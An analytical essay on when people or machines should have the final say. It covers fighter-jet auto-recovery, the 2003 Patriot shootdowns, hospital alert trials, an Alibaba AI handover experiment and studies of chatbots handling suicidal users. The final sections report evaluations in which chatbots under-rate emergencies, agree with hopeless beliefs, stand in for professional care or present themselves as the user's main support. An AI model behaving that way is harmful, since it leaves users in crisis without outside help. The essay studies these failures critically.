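Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 of the jets. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot was disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. A comparison of crash rates with and without the system would be better evidence, because a tally of saves leaves out needless recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent. But some individual cases leave little doubt that it prevented a crash. Popular Science describes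 two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. One of their jets pulled up from about 2,600 feet above the ground.

In such cases no override rule could have helped, because the pilot was unconscious and there was no time to wake him. Fighter Sweep reports that a student pilot went from losing control to full recovery in just under 30 seconds, and that a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about half that time.

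Acting so late also avoids most disagreements between the pilot and the system. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would get in their way. By the last moment, almost any pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would already have turned away from it. The intervention is brief, so a mistaken one usually means only a few seconds of climbing. MCAS, by contrast, could intervene by mistake repeatedly, pushing the aircraft towards the ground each time.

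### The Patriot shootdowns

A missile launch can't easily be reversed, unlike a fighter jet's recovery manoeuvre. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

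The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the aircraft didn't answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew fired on the aircraft themselves and had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

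A minute might have been enough for a crew that knew what else was in the sky. But this crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but that operator training never covered this. He later concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control.

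Commanders responded by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone took the extra step of making a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, but the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no enemy missile to intercept, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The extra step failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that readying a launcher would cause it to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted.

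The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another shootdown much less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. No more missiles came, so the stricter rule was never tested during the war.

People should not have to approve every shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and that none caused damage or deaths. It judged that the largely automatic approach suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the system was likely to hit a friendly aircraft even if it misclassified them very rarely. The board wanted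 operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that they need it in a crowded sky, but warns that trying to supervise every shot in a mass missile attack could overwhelm them.

### Who should have the last word?

The right answer depends on who has better information, how soon harm will come, and which mistakes can be put right afterwards.

| Situation | Better information | Time left | Who should have the last word |
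|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners about to collide | TCAS, which coordinates both aircraft | About 35 seconds | The machine, with an exception for obvious danger |
| A false sensor reading on a 737 MAX | The pilots, if the cockpit makes the fault clear | Minutes | The pilots, through an override that lasts |
| An unconscious fighter pilot | The machine | Seconds | The machine, with an override for a pilot who is awake |
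| A possible enemy missile in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Headquarters, if the crew can reach it | About a minute | A person, who must approve the shot |
| A mass attack by ballistic missiles | The machine | Too little to judge each shot | The machine, within limits that people set beforehand |

A machine's speed alone doesn't determine how easy an override should be, because a fast machine with one faulty sensor makes its mistakes sooner. In the Tornado case, headquarters was better informed than the crew, so a working radio would have helped the crew more than an easier veto.

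When only one of two mistakes is permanent, the choice that risks it should take more steps. Holding fire for a few seconds against an uncertain target is often reversible, but launching is not, so it makes sense to require one action to stop and more than one to fire. This rule is harder to apply to a drug order, because blocking the order can also do lasting harm if the patient needs treatment at once. It is harder still to apply to an incoming missile, since failing to fire may be as irreversible as firing.

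In the flood town, the forecaster should be able to order an evacuation with one action, even against the software's forecast. Cancelling a text the software has drafted could require a reason and a second official's agreement. If that official doesn't answer within a couple of minutes and the water is close, the text should go out. The town can call people back if the gauge turns out to be broken, but a warning is too late once the water has arrived.

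## Do hospital alerts that call clinicians reduce deaths?

Hospitals supply the strongest evidence on whether calling a person reduces harm, because they can run an alert on thousands of patients, show it to staff for a random half of them, and compare the number of deaths in each half. The flood town has too few floods to test whether its rules save lives.

Hospital alert software monitors a patient's records and calls a clinician to the patient. If nobody comes, the ward's usual care continues. Unlike a robotaxi that requests help, the software has no decision of its own to hand over, so the trials test whether a call leads people to do something useful, not whether people are good at correcting an AI's decisions. Some of the alerts apply fixed rules to test results or vital signs instead of using machine learning, but this difference matters little once the call has gone out.

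Few studies of these alerts measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a systematic review, includes 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, but only three examined the model's effects in practice as well as its accuracy. One obstacle is the number of patients required. A Saudi trial needed 65,250 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 3.13% to 2.46%, according to the website Critical Care Reviews.

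### An accurate alert that didn't help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. A blood test reveals it, but doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For a random half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to a list of suggested tests but recommended no treatment for that patient. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up did not appear to that clinician again for 48 hours.

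The alert was almost never wrong. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having the condition, because of laboratory errors. But the alert brought no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. In each group, 8.9% of patients died.

Clinicians responded only slightly to the alert. They ordered a fluid drip for 38% of patients with the alert and 35% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% with it and 63% without. They consulted a kidney specialist for 24% in both groups. Wilson and colleagues point out that the condition has many causes and no proven way to limit the damage, so an alert may prompt treatment that is unnecessary or even harmful.

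### More deaths in two hospitals

At the trial's two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). The review boards had waived patients' consent because they considered the risk minimal.

The difference went the other way at the four teaching hospitals, where 213 of 2,680 patients with the alert died (7.9%), compared with 232 of 2,585 without it (9.0%). Compared with the number expected from the death rates without the alert, patients with the alert had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. The difference at the teaching hospitals could easily be chance, but one as large as that at the non-teaching hospitals would arise only about three times in 1,000 if the alert had no effect.

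That figure applies to a single comparison, but a trial involves many. If an alert does nothing and researchers test it separately at six hospitals, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one hospital shows a difference that passes the usual 5% test. With 20 independent comparisons, there is about a 6% chance that at least one shows a difference as extreme as the difference in deaths here. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They also compared several outcomes and 18 groups of patients.

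Some evidence suggests that the harm was real. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at the non-teaching hospitals had died within 14 days, the same as in the trial group without the alert, so that group's death rate wasn't unusually low. The relative increase in deaths was still 58%, down from 82%, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But Wilson and colleagues could not find out how the alert might have caused deaths. Extra fluids, changes in medication and the number of other alerts did not explain them.

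Wilson and colleagues think the result is unlikely to be due to chance but regard it as a hypothesis for others to test. That seems right. The result is also a reason for hospitals to count deaths at each site after they introduce an alert, since the trial's safety board reviewed results for all six hospitals combined, and the extra deaths didn't show up there.

### A score built on nurses' concern

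Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it. A worried nurse may check a patient every two hours when the ward requires it every six, or withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to find such patterns in nurses' records, and updates each patient's green, yellow or red score every hour. Its designers wanted to avoid tiring staff with alerts, so they set the limits so that only 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow, as Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*.

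Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 37 of 74 units in four US hospitals to display the score (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). Nurses and doctors there saw a coloured icon beside each patient's name. The icon didn't interrupt them, and the hospitals didn't change their rules on what to do when a patient was getting worse.

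The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the score (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without it (0.95%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients also went home sooner. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, as would be expected if staff were recognising danger earlier.

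NEJM Clinician estimates from the raw death rates that the score, shown as a coloured icon, prevented one death for every 250 patients. That is probably too high. Twelve of the 37 units without the score were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 with it, so the group without the score may have included more very ill patients. The adjusted result implies a smaller but still large benefit of about one death prevented per 300 patients.

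The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay. A patient who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. The score led to more transfers, so it could have lowered the death count without saving anyone. But there were only about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths than the comparison group's rates would predict, so the extra transfers probably can't explain the whole difference.

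Many patients also moved between units with and without the score. The researchers had planned to compare whole units over time but compared individual stays instead. They assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. According to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the 2025 *Nature Medicine* version of the study, which lists these changes, the main outcomes stayed the same.

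The score may not work as well elsewhere, because it depends on how nurses keep records. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that these habits vary even within a unit, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs late. In a surge, nurses might be more worried than usual, but their records might show it less. The trial's timing is reassuring, because it ran from October 2020 to October 2022, when the pandemic had left many hospitals short of staff.

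### Nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, uses software called Advance Alert Monitor to estimate each ward patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care unexpectedly within the next 12 hours. The software updates the estimate every hour and, when the chance reaches 8%, alerts a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reviews the patient's records and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who can begin treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a discussion about palliative care. The remote nurse then checks that the agreed steps happen.

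The ward staff never see the alert itself, and the rapid-response nurse has no patients of her own, so she is free to come. The system issues about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Keeping alerts this infrequent means it catches only about half of the patients who deteriorate.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the introduction of an alert system at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals using the system, compared with 20.4% at hospitals not yet using it. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that it prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients. Patients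 who never reached the threshold did no worse, so they don't seem to have been harmed by the extra attention given to others.

These results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Kaiser randomised the order in which the first three hospitals started using the system, but scheduled the other 16 for practical and geographic reasons. Most patients without the system were also treated earlier, so any general improvement in care could look like a benefit of the alerts. The death rate after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals once the system was running, but either the programme or a general improvement in care could explain the fall.

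Escobar and colleagues adjusted for such trends, but they couldn't identify what the staff had done differently. Treatments, vital-sign measurements and resuscitation decisions showed no clinically significant change. They therefore couldn't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture, which might have come with the programme's training and attention.

Wilson and colleagues cite a study of 64,512 patients in which deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a kidney-injury system was introduced. But a UK trial that introduced kidney-injury measures at hospitals in random order, covering 24,059 episodes, found no change in deaths. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, report that deaths on two UK ward areas fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 after software began sending abnormal vital signs to a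 rapid-response team. Over the same period, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135, so something about the patients or their care changed besides the alerts.

Comparing fast and slow responses to the same alert can also mislead, because the two groups of patients may differ. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a sepsis system that monitored 590,736 patients, and reports lower mortality linked to clinicians' confirmation of its alerts. But clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the ward is quiet or the signs are obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

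### A benefit that appears only after adjustment

The Saudi trial, called SCREEN, tested a sepsis alert on 60,055 ward patients at five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021), required both a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge the alert. The alert screen then guided them through an assessment and possible treatments.

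*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) used a stepped-wedge design. Every ward began with the alert hidden, and the researchers switched it on in a few wards at a time, in random order, until all had it. The random order made this fairer than Kaiser's rollout, because nobody could choose the best-prepared wards to go first. But patients with the alert still came mostly from the later months.

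According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without. After adjustment for timing and differences between wards, the alert was associated with 15% fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Both results can be true. Suppose that, without an alert, 3.2% of patients die in the first year and 4.2% in the second, and that the alert prevents 15% of deaths. If 80% of the patients without the alert come from the first year and 80% of those with it come from the second, 3.4% die in each group. The adjustment recovers the benefit only if it correctly estimates how much higher the risk of death was in the second year. If it overestimates this, it also overestimates how many deaths the alert prevented.

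The pandemic made that estimate difficult. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The researchers lengthened two stages of the trial and excluded data from wards while they served as intensive care units. *Sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a critical commentary in Sensible Medicine, objects that the paper never discusses the lack of a difference in deaths before adjustment.

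Similar adjustments suggest that the alert did harm. The odds of an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, and the odds of a gut infection that often follows antibiotics were 30% higher. Someone who trusts the adjusted fall in deaths can't simply dismiss these results. Among patients who set off the alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when clinicians were shown it, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. The extra treatment may have saved some patients and injured others who didn't need it.

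### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

An emergency dispatcher has far less time than a ward nurse. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. In a random half of the calls it flagged as possible cardiac arrests, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

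Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed in the alert group and recognised the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points in how often dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% without the alert, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The trial also measured recognition rather than survival. Patients' hearts restarted in 32% of cases with the alert and 29% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

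Ignoring the alert was often reasonable, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. This 2.7% increase would be harder to manage in a disaster.

### What separates success from failure?

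| Alert | Who receives it | Required response | Result with and without the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury (Wilson and colleagues) | Any clinician who can order treatment, typically seven per patient | None; the suggested tests are optional | 8.9% died in both groups |
| CONCERN (Rossetti and colleagues) | Nurses and doctors on the unit | None beyond existing rules | 0.55% and 0.95% died |
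| Advance Alert Monitor (Escobar and colleagues) | A remote nurse, then a rapid-response nurse | Examine the patient and call the doctor | 15.8% and 20.4% died, but not fully randomised |
| SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues) | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and medical team | Acknowledge the alert and assess the patient | 3.2% and 3.1% died; 15% fewer deaths after adjustment |
| Cardiac arrest (Blomberg and colleagues) | The dispatcher on the call | Send an ambulance and a doctor, or ignore the alert | Dispatchers recognised 93.1% and 90.5% of arrests |

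The alerts' precision doesn't explain these results. The kidney alert was right more than 99% of the time and didn't help, while a patient who just reaches Kaiser's threshold has only about a one-in-twelve chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. A correct alert is of little use without an effective response, as with the monitor alarms that were accurate but needed no action. It can be worth checking on a patient after an uncertain alert if the check takes little effort and the patient might die.

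Whether an effective treatment exists better explains why some alerts help and others don't. The software notified a pharmacist in both of the following trials. In the first randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts, with 2,393 patients, paging the doctor and pharmacist changed neither care nor deaths, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the pharmacist could speed up antibiotics. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients typically spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert.

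But having a good treatment doesn't guarantee that an alert will help. Chest compressions and a defibrillator can save someone in cardiac arrest, yet the Copenhagen alert didn't lead dispatchers to start giving instructions significantly more often. Telling clinicians exactly what to do doesn't always help either. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), the alerts went to clinicians whose patients had kidney injury and were taking drugs that could make it worse. Clinicians stopped more of these drugs, but *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler) reports better outcomes only in a subgroup. That benefit deserves the same caution as the extra deaths in the earlier trial's subgroup.

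A named responder might matter because people who share an alert can leave it to each other. That fits Kaiser's success and the failure of the kidney pop-up, which typically reached seven clinicians per patient. It doesn't fit CONCERN, whose icon was visible to the whole team and assigned to nobody. It also doesn't fit a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts went to a rapid-response team. Escobar and colleagues note that patients in that trial had shorter stays but no fewer deaths or transfers to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, however, and could have missed a modest benefit.

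Kaiser's filter seems to protect ward staff from interruptions. A different automated warning score, which had no filter, frustrated clinicians with excessive alerts, and frontline nurses largely ignored it. Deaths did not change, according to a study by Bedoya and colleagues, as described by Escobar and colleagues. CONCERN had no filter either, but it may not have needed one because its icon didn't interrupt anyone. Screening takes time, so it suits a warning that comes 12 hours ahead but not a cardiac arrest.

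Attaching a set response to an alert hasn't reliably helped. In a randomised trial of 2,208 patients, Li, Wu and colleagues (*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 2024) combined a kidney-injury alert with a bundle of recommended care. Staff diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but the patients' kidneys recovered no better. CONCERN had no set response, yet its use was followed by fewer deaths.

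Early warning is consistent with more of the results. In earlier tests, CONCERN flagged deterioration 42 hours before a widely used score based on vital signs, and Kaiser's system predicts deterioration 12 hours ahead. The kidney alert appears after the injury has begun, and the Copenhagen alert could have saved about 20 seconds. Extra time may let staff use skills they already have, without a new protocol. But the trial by Kollef and colleagues also used alerts meant to predict deterioration, and deaths didn't fall.

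These comparisons don't show which feature matters, because the trials also differ in their patients, diseases and hospitals. A hospital could test one feature, such as whether a remote nurse screens the alert first, by varying it at random while keeping the alert the same. Some newer studies still compare periods that may differ in other ways. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026), a before-and-after study at a Swiss hospital, excluded COVID-19 wards, but its "before" period ran from January 2020 to October 2021, when the pandemic could have strained the other wards too.

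It is also unclear how well Kaiser's design would work in a crisis, since the study ended a year before the pandemic. The remote nurses serve 21 hospitals, and a pandemic could overwhelm them with alerts from all 21 at once, as the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants. Short-staffed hospitals would also be tempted to give the rapid-response nurses patients of their own, leaving them no spare time to answer calls. A hospital that depends on these nurses should therefore decide before a surge how many to keep free, and how far to raise the alert threshold if they can't answer every call.

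## Does it help when a chatbot hands a distressed user to a person?

A hospital alert calls a nurse to a patient who is already on the ward, but a chatbot's user may be alone at home with nobody else aware that anything is wrong. If he writes that he wants to die, four steps must happen before a person can help him.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software recognises danger in what he writes | He only hints at it, or the warning sign is buried in a long conversation |
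| Response | The chatbot gives him a hotline number, transfers him to a counsellor, alerts someone he knows or calls emergency services | He doesn't ring the number, the counsellor is busy, or a false alarm brings the police to his door |
| Passing on context | The person who takes over learns what he has said | He has to start again with a stranger |
| Follow-up | Someone checks whether he got help | The conversation moves on and nobody finds out |

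When a chatbot gives a distressed user a hotline number, the user still has to make the call. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide go on to call it. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help.

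Suppose 100 users are in danger, and a chatbot recognises 95 of them and gives each a crisis line's number. If a fifth of those 95 call and the line answers nine calls in ten, about 17 people reach a counsellor. Perfect detection would raise that to 18, but persuading twice as many to call would raise it to 34.

### Alibaba's upset customers

The Chinese company Alibaba tested a simpler handover, from a customer-service AI to the worker supervising it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping site Taobao in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that dealt with standard requests, and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves, without the agent.

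Software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over whenever they chose.

Standard requests, which were about 6% of chats, took about 15% less time with the agent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear change in how often customers came back about the same problem within a week. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from those chats less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and not clearly better or worse.

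Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by who took over and why. They compared each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Time taken | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
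| Software escalated an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The times here are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read those estimates directly as percentages, which gives 41% instead of 50% for upset customers.

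Workers who took over a technical problem did as well as workers who had handled the whole chat, although they needed more time. They did much worse with upset customers, and seemed to try less hard. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages to upset customers, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. Their messages showed about the same amount of empathy in both kinds of chat, as rated by a language model.

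Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing. The software tended to escalate upset customers late in the chat, when workers may have thought it was beyond saving. Workers who chose to take over did so earlier and put in about as much effort as they did on technical problems.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomise when workers took over. The matching accounted for how upset customers were in their first message but not for how quickly they lost patience afterwards, so customers who became upset may have been harder to please than their matches. A worker who joins late may also have less left to ask, so sending fewer messages doesn't necessarily mean making less effort. Ratings fell almost as much when nobody took over, which suggests that many customers disliked dealing with the agent. Alibaba could test the effect of timing by randomly varying how much frustration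 triggers an escalation.

Alibaba's handover was also much easier than one in an emergency, because the worker was already assigned to the chat and could read it, and the customer didn't have to do anything. If a takeover can go badly under those conditions, it may go worse for a suicidal user who has to call a stranger and explain everything again. This is a reason to bring in a person early and to pass on what the user has said.

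But we can't tell from the experiment how many people either step would protect. It measured satisfaction and repeat contacts, and its workers were freelancers paid per chat, whereas crisis counsellors expect callers to be upset. A suicidal user may also have chosen a chatbot to avoid talking to a person, which is what an angry customer usually wants.

### Does the chatbot recognise an emergency?

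In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms and how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Four of the cases were clear emergencies, and in 33 of the 64 responses to them (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

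The four cases covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses.

The 52% figure also depends on how the researchers asked. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each case to six other models. In the original format, which required a single-letter answer and did not let the models ask questions, the models underrated the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the patient wrote naturally and the models answered in their own words, they did so in 50%. In all of the responses behind that 50%, the models advised same-day care, which was scored as "24–48 hours" because the four-point scale had no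 same-day option.

Same-day care may be soon enough for someone struggling to breathe, depending on how quickly he gets it. So the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. That doesn't mean ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it.

Their criticism also doesn't apply to Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, in only four of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when he added normal test results. The written advice was equally urgent in both versions, so something other than urgency seems to have controlled the banner. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no suicide method in mind than for patients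 who did, even though having a method suggests greater danger.

General-purpose chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies when a single message contained all the relevant facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 written cases. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), always rating them as needing care within 24–48 hours.

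In many of those 23 errors, the chatbot identified that the patient was getting much worse or could no longer keep himself safe, but rated the case at the lower level because he wasn't actively suicidal or violent. Its stated confidence was high all 23 times, so a confidence threshold would not have caught any of them. In their other 763 errors, the chatbots rated the case as more urgent than it was.

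Real users rarely give all the facts in one message, and danger may emerge slowly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later.

### From recognition to help

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still leave out steps towards outside help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and finalised a checklist for each conversation. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards outside help that the clinician had specified.

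In most of those conversations, the chatbot still offered some route to a person. According to the paper's figures, the final reply didn't include one in about six of every 100 recognised crises, and in about two of every 100, none of the chatbot's replies did. The typical model was much better at avoiding harm than at calming the user, meeting 95% of the criteria for harmless replies but 46% of those for de-escalation.

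Chatbots score lower when judged by stricter standards. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which tested chatbots on cases of depression in older people, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response 12 times out of 30, Gemini 8 times, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, 4 times.

Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, seem considerably more dangerous than general-purpose chatbots. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated suicidal users and public chatbots. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. General-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0, ranging from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3.

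One of the three Character.AI personas was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader", which may have raised the companion apps' average. A language model also counted the instances of harmful behaviour. Six experts reviewed its definitions of that behaviour, but their review did not cover its counts. Still, the gap between the safest chatbots and the companion apps is large enough that counting errors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

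### When the user says no

A user may also turn down the help. Nepal and colleagues tested this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots suggested outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply.

After that, the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept suggesting outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. For all five chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

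The four Claude models rarely repeated their suggestion that the user seek help from a person, but they still asked about his safety in nearly every reply while he was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its suggestion, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about his safety in fewer than 1% of replies. Chatbots that stopped suggesting help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make him less inclined to seek help from a person.

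Only 2% of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help asked why he was refusing it. Courses that train laypeople to help in a suicidal crisis teach them to ask this, because they may be able to solve the problem. For example, a user who fears being overheard on the phone could text a crisis line instead.

Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. Nepal and colleagues measured what chatbots wrote but not how it affected people, and their scripted user never became annoyed or changed his mind. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety filters that consumer apps may add.

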